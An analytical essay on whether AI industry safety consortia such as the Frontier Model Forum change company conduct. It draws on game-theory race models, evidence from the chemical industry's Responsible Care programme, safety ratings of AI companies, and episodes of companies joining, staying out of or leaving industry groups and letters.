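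Harsh penalties can also discourage members from reporting their mistakes, if other members might use a report as evidence against its sender. In the earlier example, the outside penalty was enough to make the company comply when p was 0.5. If members responded by hiding their mistakes and p fell to 0.4, the expected loss would be 0.4 × 14 = 5.6, and the company would go back to breaking the rule. A consortium might therefore promise not to punish a member for anything it promptly reports itself, and expel members only for concealing mistakes.

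Developers also have a competitive reason to stay quiet. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also told its rivals that it had a model able to find them. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled this problem with two laboratories. The first decides whether to publish proof of a danger. Publishing helps defenders but suggests that the laboratory is ahead. The second then decides whether to speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more if its rival speeds up, so in Ding's model the most advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often.

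Adding a narrower, confidential channel to Ding's model sharply reduces how often a public warning prompts the rival to speed up. A company expelled from a private exchange loses one such channel and may have to choose between warning everyone and warning no one. But the FMF's exchange connects a developer to its closest competitors, the companies it would least like to tell about its progress, so members have some reason to withhold information even when nobody is threatening to expel them.

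### A race with voluntary commitments

The calculations so far treat each company's choice separately, but in an AI race the payoff from being careful depends on what rivals do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

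Two developers race towards a powerful AI system, and in each round each one acts safely or unsafely. Acting safely costs 1 unit and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Acting unsafely costs nothing and gives a speed of 1.5. Each round the developers also divide 4 units of income from their existing products in proportion to their speeds. The race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed. The winner gets a prize of 10,000 units, which the two share if they finish together. A developer that wins by acting unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

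Suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. Averaged over the race, two safe developers get 51 each per round. If one acts unsafely, it gets about 61 on average, even allowing for the risk of disaster, while its safe rival gets 0.6. If both act unsafely, they get about 31 each. Each is therefore tempted to cut corners, although both would be better off if neither did.

At these speeds, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the temptation leads developers to act unsafely even though acting safely would give them more in total. Above that range, they choose safety without any enforcement. Below it, acting unsafely gives them more in total, and Han and colleagues regard punishing it as over-regulation.

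The model then lets the two developers promise each other, before the race starts, to act safely. The promise binds only if both make it. This gives five possible strategies.

| Strategy | Makes the promise? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other also promises, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner that cheats |
| Lenient partner | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
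| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows the cheat down. When punishment is efficient, the enforcer cuts its own speed from 1 to 0.7 to reduce the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5. When it is inefficient, the enforcer has to stop completely, while the cheat keeps moving at 0.5. Han and colleagues also tried having an institution, such as the European Union, punish the cheat without slowing the other developer. In both versions, only developers that break a promise are punished, not those that take risks openly.

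In the simulation, 100 developers met in pairs and imitated successful strategies. Open risk-takers dominated when the chance of disaster was low, enforcers when it was moderate, and independent safe developers when it was high. In the range where developers are tempted to cut corners, voluntary promises mostly led to less unsafe conduct than punishing all of it did. They also left risk-taking alone where it benefited the group. Punishment by an institution gave similar results. Some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

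Enforcers do well partly because they stop being careful themselves when another developer refuses to promise. At a 60% chance of disaster, a developer that refuses gets a payoff of about 31 against an enforcer, whereas one that promises and keeps its word gets 51, minus any cost of making the commitment. So the developer has a reason to join even though nobody penalises it for staying out. But the pressure comes from a threat to build AI unsafely, and if the refuser doesn't give in, there are two unsafe developers instead of one.

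The model omits much that matters for real consortia. It covers only promises between two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger agreements to future work, though they expect the same qualitative results. In the FMF, six companies would have to agree on whom to punish, and each could leave the punishing to the others. The model's punishment is also much stronger than expulsion from any existing AI body, since losing access to threat warnings would not cut a developer's speed by two-thirds.

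The model's most serious omission is harm to the public. A disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings but harms no one else, which is why Han and colleagues can treat unsafe development as socially beneficial even when the chance of disaster is as high as 30%. If disasters also hurt bystanders, risk-taking would be acceptable in fewer cases, and leaving open risk-takers unpunished would look much worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that many models of this kind also assume that the winner takes everything. The review suggests that consortia for shared safety benchmarks could be one reason real AI development need not follow such a race.

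People playing a similar game did not respond to risk quite as the theory would predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

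Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. In data from 338 participants, players were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers had not planned either comparison. The participants were individuals playing for modest stakes, in a game without promises or expulsions.

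Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a larger penalty would reliably change conduct, as the formula p(b + S) ≥ c implies it would. It also suggests that expulsion could backfire, because a company might become less careful if it fell behind after losing access to the group or saw its former partners cutting corners.

### The case for cooperation

Threats are only one way to get competitors to behave responsibly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that many AI companies would like to be more careful than competition allows, and would be if they could trust their rivals to do the same. The three authors, who worked at OpenAI, identified five conditions that make such cooperation more likely:

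- the companies trust each other;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much;
- a company that exploits the others' cooperation doesn't gain much;
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The threat of exclusion works mainly on the fourth condition, by taking away some of what a company gains from cheating. It can damage the first, especially if members suspect that a rival voted to expel a company for commercial reasons. It also reduces what everyone gains from cooperation, as the lost incident reports show. A consortium has other tools that exclude no one. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about what rivals are doing, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

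They acknowledge that their argument is weaker if being first brings little advantage, since companies then have less reason to rush. For most of the paper they also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can make it true. The same caution applies to the formula for compliance, which leaves out employees and managers who would follow a safety rule because they think it is right.

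Competition doesn't always reduce safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the companies that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally led to more investment in safety. Customers may therefore supply some of the pressure that a consortium lacks, though this doesn't refute Askell and colleagues, who were concerned with competition between the developers themselves.

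If competitors want to be careful but can't trust each other, they may welcome a rule that binds them all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a minimum safety standard can leave both a general-purpose AI developer and a company that adapts its model better off. But in some cases a weak standard leads the general-purpose developer to cut its own spending on safety, and the final product is less safe than it would have been with no standard. The model concerns government regulation, but a consortium could have the same problem if it set its rules low enough to keep every member.

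## Is membership a reliable sign that a company is safer?

Members of an industry safety programme can be safer than other companies on one kind of harm but not on another. In the best-studied programme, run by the US chemical industry, members had fewer accidents than comparable non-members, but they cut pollution no faster and may have polluted more. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) score far better than non-members in the available ratings of AI companies. However, those ratings mostly measure what companies publish, and the companies that joined probably differed from the others before they joined.

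### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to the industry's own figures. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation by itself. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. In a chapter on the environmental codes of US trade associations, Nash observes that such codes have appeared only in industries the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

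Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 required management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to waste, but no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste continually, but by no particular amount, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but in Responsible Care's first decade it expelled no one for breaking the codes.

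A programme like this is a good place to look for adverse selection, because a company with a poor record could join with little effort and get credit for it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that larger US plants must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

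Companies that were dirty for their line of business were more likely to be members in 1990. Large companies, companies with well-known names and companies that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to be members, and all three groups had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. They also warned that members might have looked dirtier simply because they reported their emissions more fully.

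Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their line of business. The programme may not have caused this, since the companies that chose to join may have had plants that were harder to clean up. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that in effect compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving, which removes any difference between companies that stays constant over time. The effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this analysis had little data to use. It gives no evidence that the programme reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that the programme did harm.

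Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join but wouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft gave the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow to join because it has already done some of the work. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana belongs to a member company for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By comparing plants like that one with similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, they could estimate the effect of membership itself. The other factors they used were whether a company had belonged to the trade association before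 Responsible Care existed and how common participation was in its industry.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress. Their method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't help it reduce pollution at another. If it did help, plants would become cleaner for reasons unrelated to membership, which would make the programme look better than it was, so this problem is unlikely to explain the increase. The size of the increase is less certain. In the earlier draft, which had a smaller sample, they found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and only some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7–9% in toxic air pollution.

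Membership could increase pollution if it protects companies from blame. King and Lenox suggested that a company accused of causing damage could point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. With less pressure from campaigners and regulators, it might then put less effort into cutting emissions.

The same programme appears to have done much better at reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using regulatory pressure to correct for companies' choice to join. It estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members instead gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The true effect could therefore be modest, but both estimates show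 a reduction, and even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

The difference may depend on who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers already want to prevent it and will use good advice from other companies. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, a consortium may do more to prevent harms to its own members, such as the theft of their models, than to prevent harms that fall mainly on the public.

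These results all describe Responsible Care before it had thorough outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to the pollution research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. From 2005 all participants had to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. The FMF has published no comparable system of outside checks on its members, so the early version of Responsible Care is the closer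 precedent.

### Protecting an industry's reputation

Companies might value a programme even if it did nothing to reduce pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a failure of self-regulation often harms the whole industry, not only the company responsible. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite earlier research in which one company's drug recall reduced the share prices of 50 rivals by about 1%.

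Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the Responsible Care programme began. Their findings also suggest that the programme reduced the harm that participants' accidents did to the rest of the industry.

This may have been a sensible response by outsiders. If companies were managing their plants better, an accident at one was weaker evidence that the others were dangerous, and the fall in accidents supports this explanation. But the programme may also have reassured people more than it should have, which would fit the pollution results. A calmer public after an accident doesn't show that any particular member is safe, and it may reduce the pressure on unsafe members.

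### AI companies and their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

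| Group | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FMF members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The six FMF members took the top six places, from OpenAI at 83.3% to Amazon and Meta at 66.7%. The best non-member, IBM, scored 53.3%. Luck is a poor explanation, even with so few companies, because if membership had nothing to do with the scores, the six members would fill the top six places in only about one in 8,000 random orderings.

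Some of the difference comes from the scoring itself. Amazon and Anthropic each received two points because the FMF shares information among its members. Every FMF member met the two indicators behind those points, but if both indicators were removed from all 16 companies' scores, members would still average about 73% and non-members about 42%.

A more serious problem is that members and non-members are different kinds of company. Many of the White House indicators reward publishing, as the FMF's entry criteria do, so a company that qualifies for the FMF is likely to score well whether or not it joins. The non-members include Palantir, Salesforce and Adobe, whose businesses differ from the members'. Wang and colleagues argue that some commitments made little sense for some signatories.

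The date of signing doesn't separate these explanations, because the July 2023 group consists of the six FMF members and one other company, Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group, but a single company is at most weak evidence that membership matters more than signing early. The four founders of the FMF averaged 78%, compared with 67% for Amazon and Meta, which joined later. Longer membership may have raised the founders' scores, or the companies most interested in safety may have founded the FMF. To find out, researchers would need to score the same companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out, but Wang and colleagues' scores cover a single point in time.

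High scores also don't necessarily mean safe conduct, because companies earned points for good steps even when they did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Conversely, a company would score nothing for excellent security that it kept secret. FMF members met fewer than half of the indicators on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, and Meta met none. This could reflect poor security or a reasonable reluctance to describe security measures in public.

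### The latest safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published more recent ratings in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The overall scores use the US grade scale, on which a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0. The table gives the grades for two of the six areas.

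| Company | FMF member? | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

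The four graded FMF members average 2.07 overall, and the five non-members average 0.64. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft. As with the White House scores, every graded member ranks above every non-member.

The grades separate members from non-members less clearly on current harms, the area closest to measuring outcomes. This area covers performance on safety tests, the strength of safeguards, and real incidents. Meta received a lower grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese non-members without published safety frameworks. One reviewer cited Meta's problems with children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. This comparison is also imperfect, since a company with more users has more opportunities to cause harm and journalists may watch it more closely.

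Nationality also complicates the comparison. Three of the five non-members are Chinese, one is French, and only xAI is American. The institute points out that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they work under different laws and standards. A rating that relies heavily on voluntary publications may therefore underestimate them. The institute also counts whether companies answered its survey. All four FMF members answered it, but only one non-member did.

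That leaves Meta and xAI as the closest available pair. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI ranked above Meta, even though Meta had belonged to the FMF for more than a year. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Neither company's membership status had changed, so joining or leaving the FMF can't explain the reversal. Meta had published a more detailed framework and done more testing. xAI had failed to return the survey for the first time, and reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of real people, including minors. The institute had also added indicators on incidents and military use since the previous edition, so the two sets of grades are not strictly comparable.

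Membership also did not stop companies from weakening their pledges. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made pausing depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had replaced them.

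In partial defence of these companies, only a company that has promised to pause can retract that promise, and four of the five non-members have published no framework. A promise to pause if others do could also be useful if the companies had a way to check on each other, which a consortium might provide. But outsiders who took FMF membership in 2024 as a sign that a company would stop at a dangerous threshold would have been relying on a pledge the company later weakened.

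### What an admission rule certifies

The FMF's admission criteria mostly concern documents and processes, as the Responsible Care codes did. Suppose a developer publishes a framework, tests a new model for skill in biology, pays an outside group to test it again, and releases it. Three weeks later, users find a simple way around its safeguards. The developer could have met every FMF criterion, because none sets a maximum failure rate for safeguards.

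Even the processes may be weaker than they sound. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using the model widely before some external testing had finished. An applicant in any of these situations could truthfully tell the FMF that it supports third-party evaluation.

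A consortium could instead ask for results, such as how often a model's safeguards fail under a standard set of attacks, or how quickly the company fixes flaws that outsiders report. For this to work, someone other than the company would have to check the figures. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because US law required plants to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The institute says it cannot independently verify AI companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

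Results are also a poor guide to the worst risks, because disasters are rare. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful one has a 1 in 100 chance. After five years, the careless developer still has a 77% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one, so outsiders can't learn much from a clean record about whether a developer is careful. For such risks, checking a company's processes may be the best a consortium can do. Responsible Care's codes set no targets for results either, and its members still had fewer accidents.

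### Could a consortium raise standards for everyone?

Comparing members with non-members may also miss much of a consortium's benefit. Suppose the FMF publishes a testing method that all developers adopt, whether or not they are members, and it halves the number of harmful failures at each one. Both groups improve equally, so the comparison shows no benefit from the FMF.

Something like this may have happened in the chemical industry. King and Lenox found that the industry cut emissions faster after 1990 because non-members sped up, while members continued at about their earlier pace. They suggested that Responsible Care might have led campaigners and others to pay more attention to companies outside it. Under its codes, members were also supposed to check their suppliers' and customers' environmental practices and provide training where necessary, so some of its methods could have spread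 through ordinary business.

However, the timing doesn't prove that Responsible Care caused the change. The government began collecting emissions reports in 1987, and federal rules forced many plants to install cleaner technology whether or not their owners were members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was improving mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Spillover doesn't easily explain the finding that membership increased pollution, unless non-members gained more from the programme than members did.

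The FMF's public guidance could also help outsiders, and xAI cited it for a time. But in July 2026, almost three years after the FMF began releasing its guidance, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still had no published safety framework. Mistral had signed a pledge to develop one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Where frameworks have improved, new laws may be a bigger reason than the guidance, because the institute found that companies were publishing fuller versions as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. If the FMF's guidance spreads more widely, the gap between members and non-members should narrow, and membership will become a weaker sign of safety even though the industry as a whole is safer.

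## What have companies and campaigners signalled by staying out or leaving?

Outsiders learn little from an absence until someone explains it. One campaign group published its reasons for leaving the Partnership on AI in 2020, and Anthropic published its reasons for not signing an industry letter in 2026. In most other cases, the company gave a short explanation or none, and journalists and competitors suggested a motive, usually either a view about safety or a wish to protect sales.

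### Two departures from the Partnership on AI

The Chinese search company Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020. Knight (2020) reported that June, in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, that Baidu had cited the cost of membership and a weaker financial outlook. Baidu said it was discussing renewal, and the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said the company hoped to return in 2021.

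Cost is a weak explanation for Baidu's departure. The Partnership would not disclose Baidu's dues, but it had projected revenue of $8.1 million. If its 23 for-profit members had supplied all of that equally, each would have paid about $350,000. Baidu's 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion. A department told to cut its budget might still drop a membership that brought in no business, but politics may have mattered more. The US government was tightening trade restrictions on Chinese AI companies, though not yet on Baidu, and no other Chinese company had joined the Partnership. Neither side cited politics, and both had reasons not to. The only visible effect was that the Partnership no longer had a Chinese member.

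Access Now, a digital rights group, was much more explicit when it resigned that October after about a year as a member. In a public letter, it complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that membership had not changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult campaigners systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, but the members' views were too far apart for the Partnership ever to support one.

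According to VentureBeat (2020), two of those members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition. Both announced a temporary halt to sales to US police in June 2020, during nationwide protests. The timing suggests that they were responding to the protests and not to the Partnership.

Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's part in a deepfake detection challenge, and said that work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the issue internally, but she would not name all the companies involved. The Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. Outsiders therefore couldn't check Access Now's claim that civil society's role was shrinking or Lyons's claim that companies were improving.

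Access Now had no product to protect and gave up a place in the consortium's discussions by leaving, so it is believable that the group found membership useless for its own aims. Its departure is weaker evidence that membership was useless to campaigners generally, because the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had all led or supported bans on facial recognition, were still members. The disagreement also went back to when Access Now joined and wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" towards binding safeguards.

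The resignation had no obvious effect on the Partnership. It still took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition, a policy Lyons defended as a judgement about where it could have most impact. The following February its acting director published an extract from her letter introducing the annual report (Finlay (2021), in *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*). She praised the year's "successes in consensus-building" and mentioned neither departure.

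### The AI Alliance and the EU code

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them. Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) only in May 2024, so ITPro's guess that the FMF kept companies out of the Alliance doesn't explain Amazon's absence. Meta joined the FMF at the same time as Amazon, so leading one body evidently did not prevent a company from joining the other.

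Business interests explain the membership list somewhat better. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, and backers such as AMD, Intel and Dell sold hardware to people who would use such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly sold access to models they kept to themselves. But Meta's openness had commercial limits. ITPro noted that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2, a rule that affected only its biggest competitors. ITPro reported no explanation from any of the five absent companies, and no evidence that IBM and Meta had invited them.

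Commentators treated refusals to sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI much like refusals to join a consortium. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it obeys the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and criticised the copyright rules as excessive.

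xAI's partial signature is the more informative of the two decisions, because it separates safety from the other subjects. xAI accepted the safety commitments and objected to rules on matters such as training data, where it had an obvious commercial interest. Meta rejected all three chapters together, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it objected to the safety chapter at all. They also couldn't have predicted either decision from the FMF's membership list: Meta was a member and xAI was not.

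### The open-weights letter

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. In July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding how to respond to increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

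Two days later, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories accepted that developers cannot recall weights after releasing them. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Some signatories also stood to make money, since wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia (Shepard, 2026).

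OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described them as the closed-model leaders "who would gain most from a crackdown". By Monday, OpenAI and Google had signed. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) had been more cautious, noting that Google regularly releases open models and that neither Google nor Anthropic had yet commented. An early list of signatories may only show whom the organisers reached in time and whose lawyers responded quickly.

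OpenAI may have signed the letter without changing its position. Its spokesperson had already told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was not an argument against openness, while asking for a national framework to evaluate models and manage risks. Signing also required very little of OpenAI, because the letter did not commit anyone to release a model.

Anthropic was the only major US developer that had not signed. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) quoted David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that the whole technology industry "save for Anthropic" now supported open-source AI. She also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had made much the same case for itself in June, when the US government forced it to switch off its most powerful model.

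Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post published by the company on 27 July that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he wrote that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, but developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

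Amodei overstated the letter's claims. The signatories had written that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need capable models, which does not imply that defenders will win. There was still a real disagreement, because the signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wanted to catch dangerous models before they harmed anyone. A mandatory test that blocked an open model's release could also count as one of the restrictions the signatories opposed.

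Anthropic also had commercial reasons to stay off the letter. Amodei's proposals don't show which reasons mattered more, because a company worried only about safety might make the same proposals as one worried about its competitors. He opposed banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, even though he recognised that a ban would protect US developers from competition. But he supported tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Both would slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was accused of distilling one of Anthropic's models, which it denied.

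By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter. The episode fits well with Potoski and Prakash's suggestion that outsiders may punish absence without rewarding participation. Few signatories attracted individual attention, while criticism of Anthropic was loud enough that its chief executive answered it within three days, though he did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the most isolated AI leader but reported that its business customers were still paying premium prices. The article appeared only five days after the letter, too early to rule out any loss of business.

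The same article reported that Anthropic had joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in petitioning the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anyone who judged the company only by the open-weights letter would have missed this.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On the day Amodei published his post, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open security tools for AI. The timing encouraged readers to conflate the alliance with the letter. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* presented the launch as Nvidia doubling down on its position. Nvidia also used the launch to lobby, asking policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". But the alliance is a standing body with technical work, and its founders did not present it as a campaign against closed models. Nvidia wrote in *Industry Leaders Unite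 in Open Secure AI Alliance* that the world needs both open and closed models.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* named 36 partners besides Nvidia, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, Mistral and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that it was "not clear why" they were absent. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told him that the major frontier developers needed to be involved.

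The alliance grew quickly and had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The most significant newcomer was Amazon, which had not been on the launch list. It was contributing two open-source projects, an authorisation language called Cedar and a toolkit for building agents. Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft were among the other contributors. The alliance also proposed SAFE, its scheme for reporting AI incidents, on 4 August.

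The current roster doesn't show when each member joined. Nvidia expanded the list in its launch post to 122 names, counting itself, and describes them all as "inaugural partners". They include Amazon and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reported Canonical's arrival on 7 September, six weeks after the launch. Membership lists also differ between sources, as SiliconANGLE counted the investment company BlackRock, which is not on Nvidia's roster.

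On 2 September the Linux Foundation, a partner from the start, took over the alliance. The stated purpose of the move was to give competitors a neutral place to work together, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group, and he expected companies to contribute more readily after the move.

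The move gave the three absent developers a reason to reconsider if Nvidia's control had been their main obstacle, but none of them is on the expanded roster. Goodtech still put the membership at more than 120 in September, so most of the growth seems to have come in the first eight days. Large companies can take months to approve a membership, however, so the three developers' absence in September doesn't show that the change of management made no difference.

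Nvidia invited governments, industry and researchers to join the Open Secure AI Alliance, but some journalists described the absence of certain companies as exclusion. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, wrote that there was "no room for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google". The alliance now has an enrolment link on its website and states no admission criteria.

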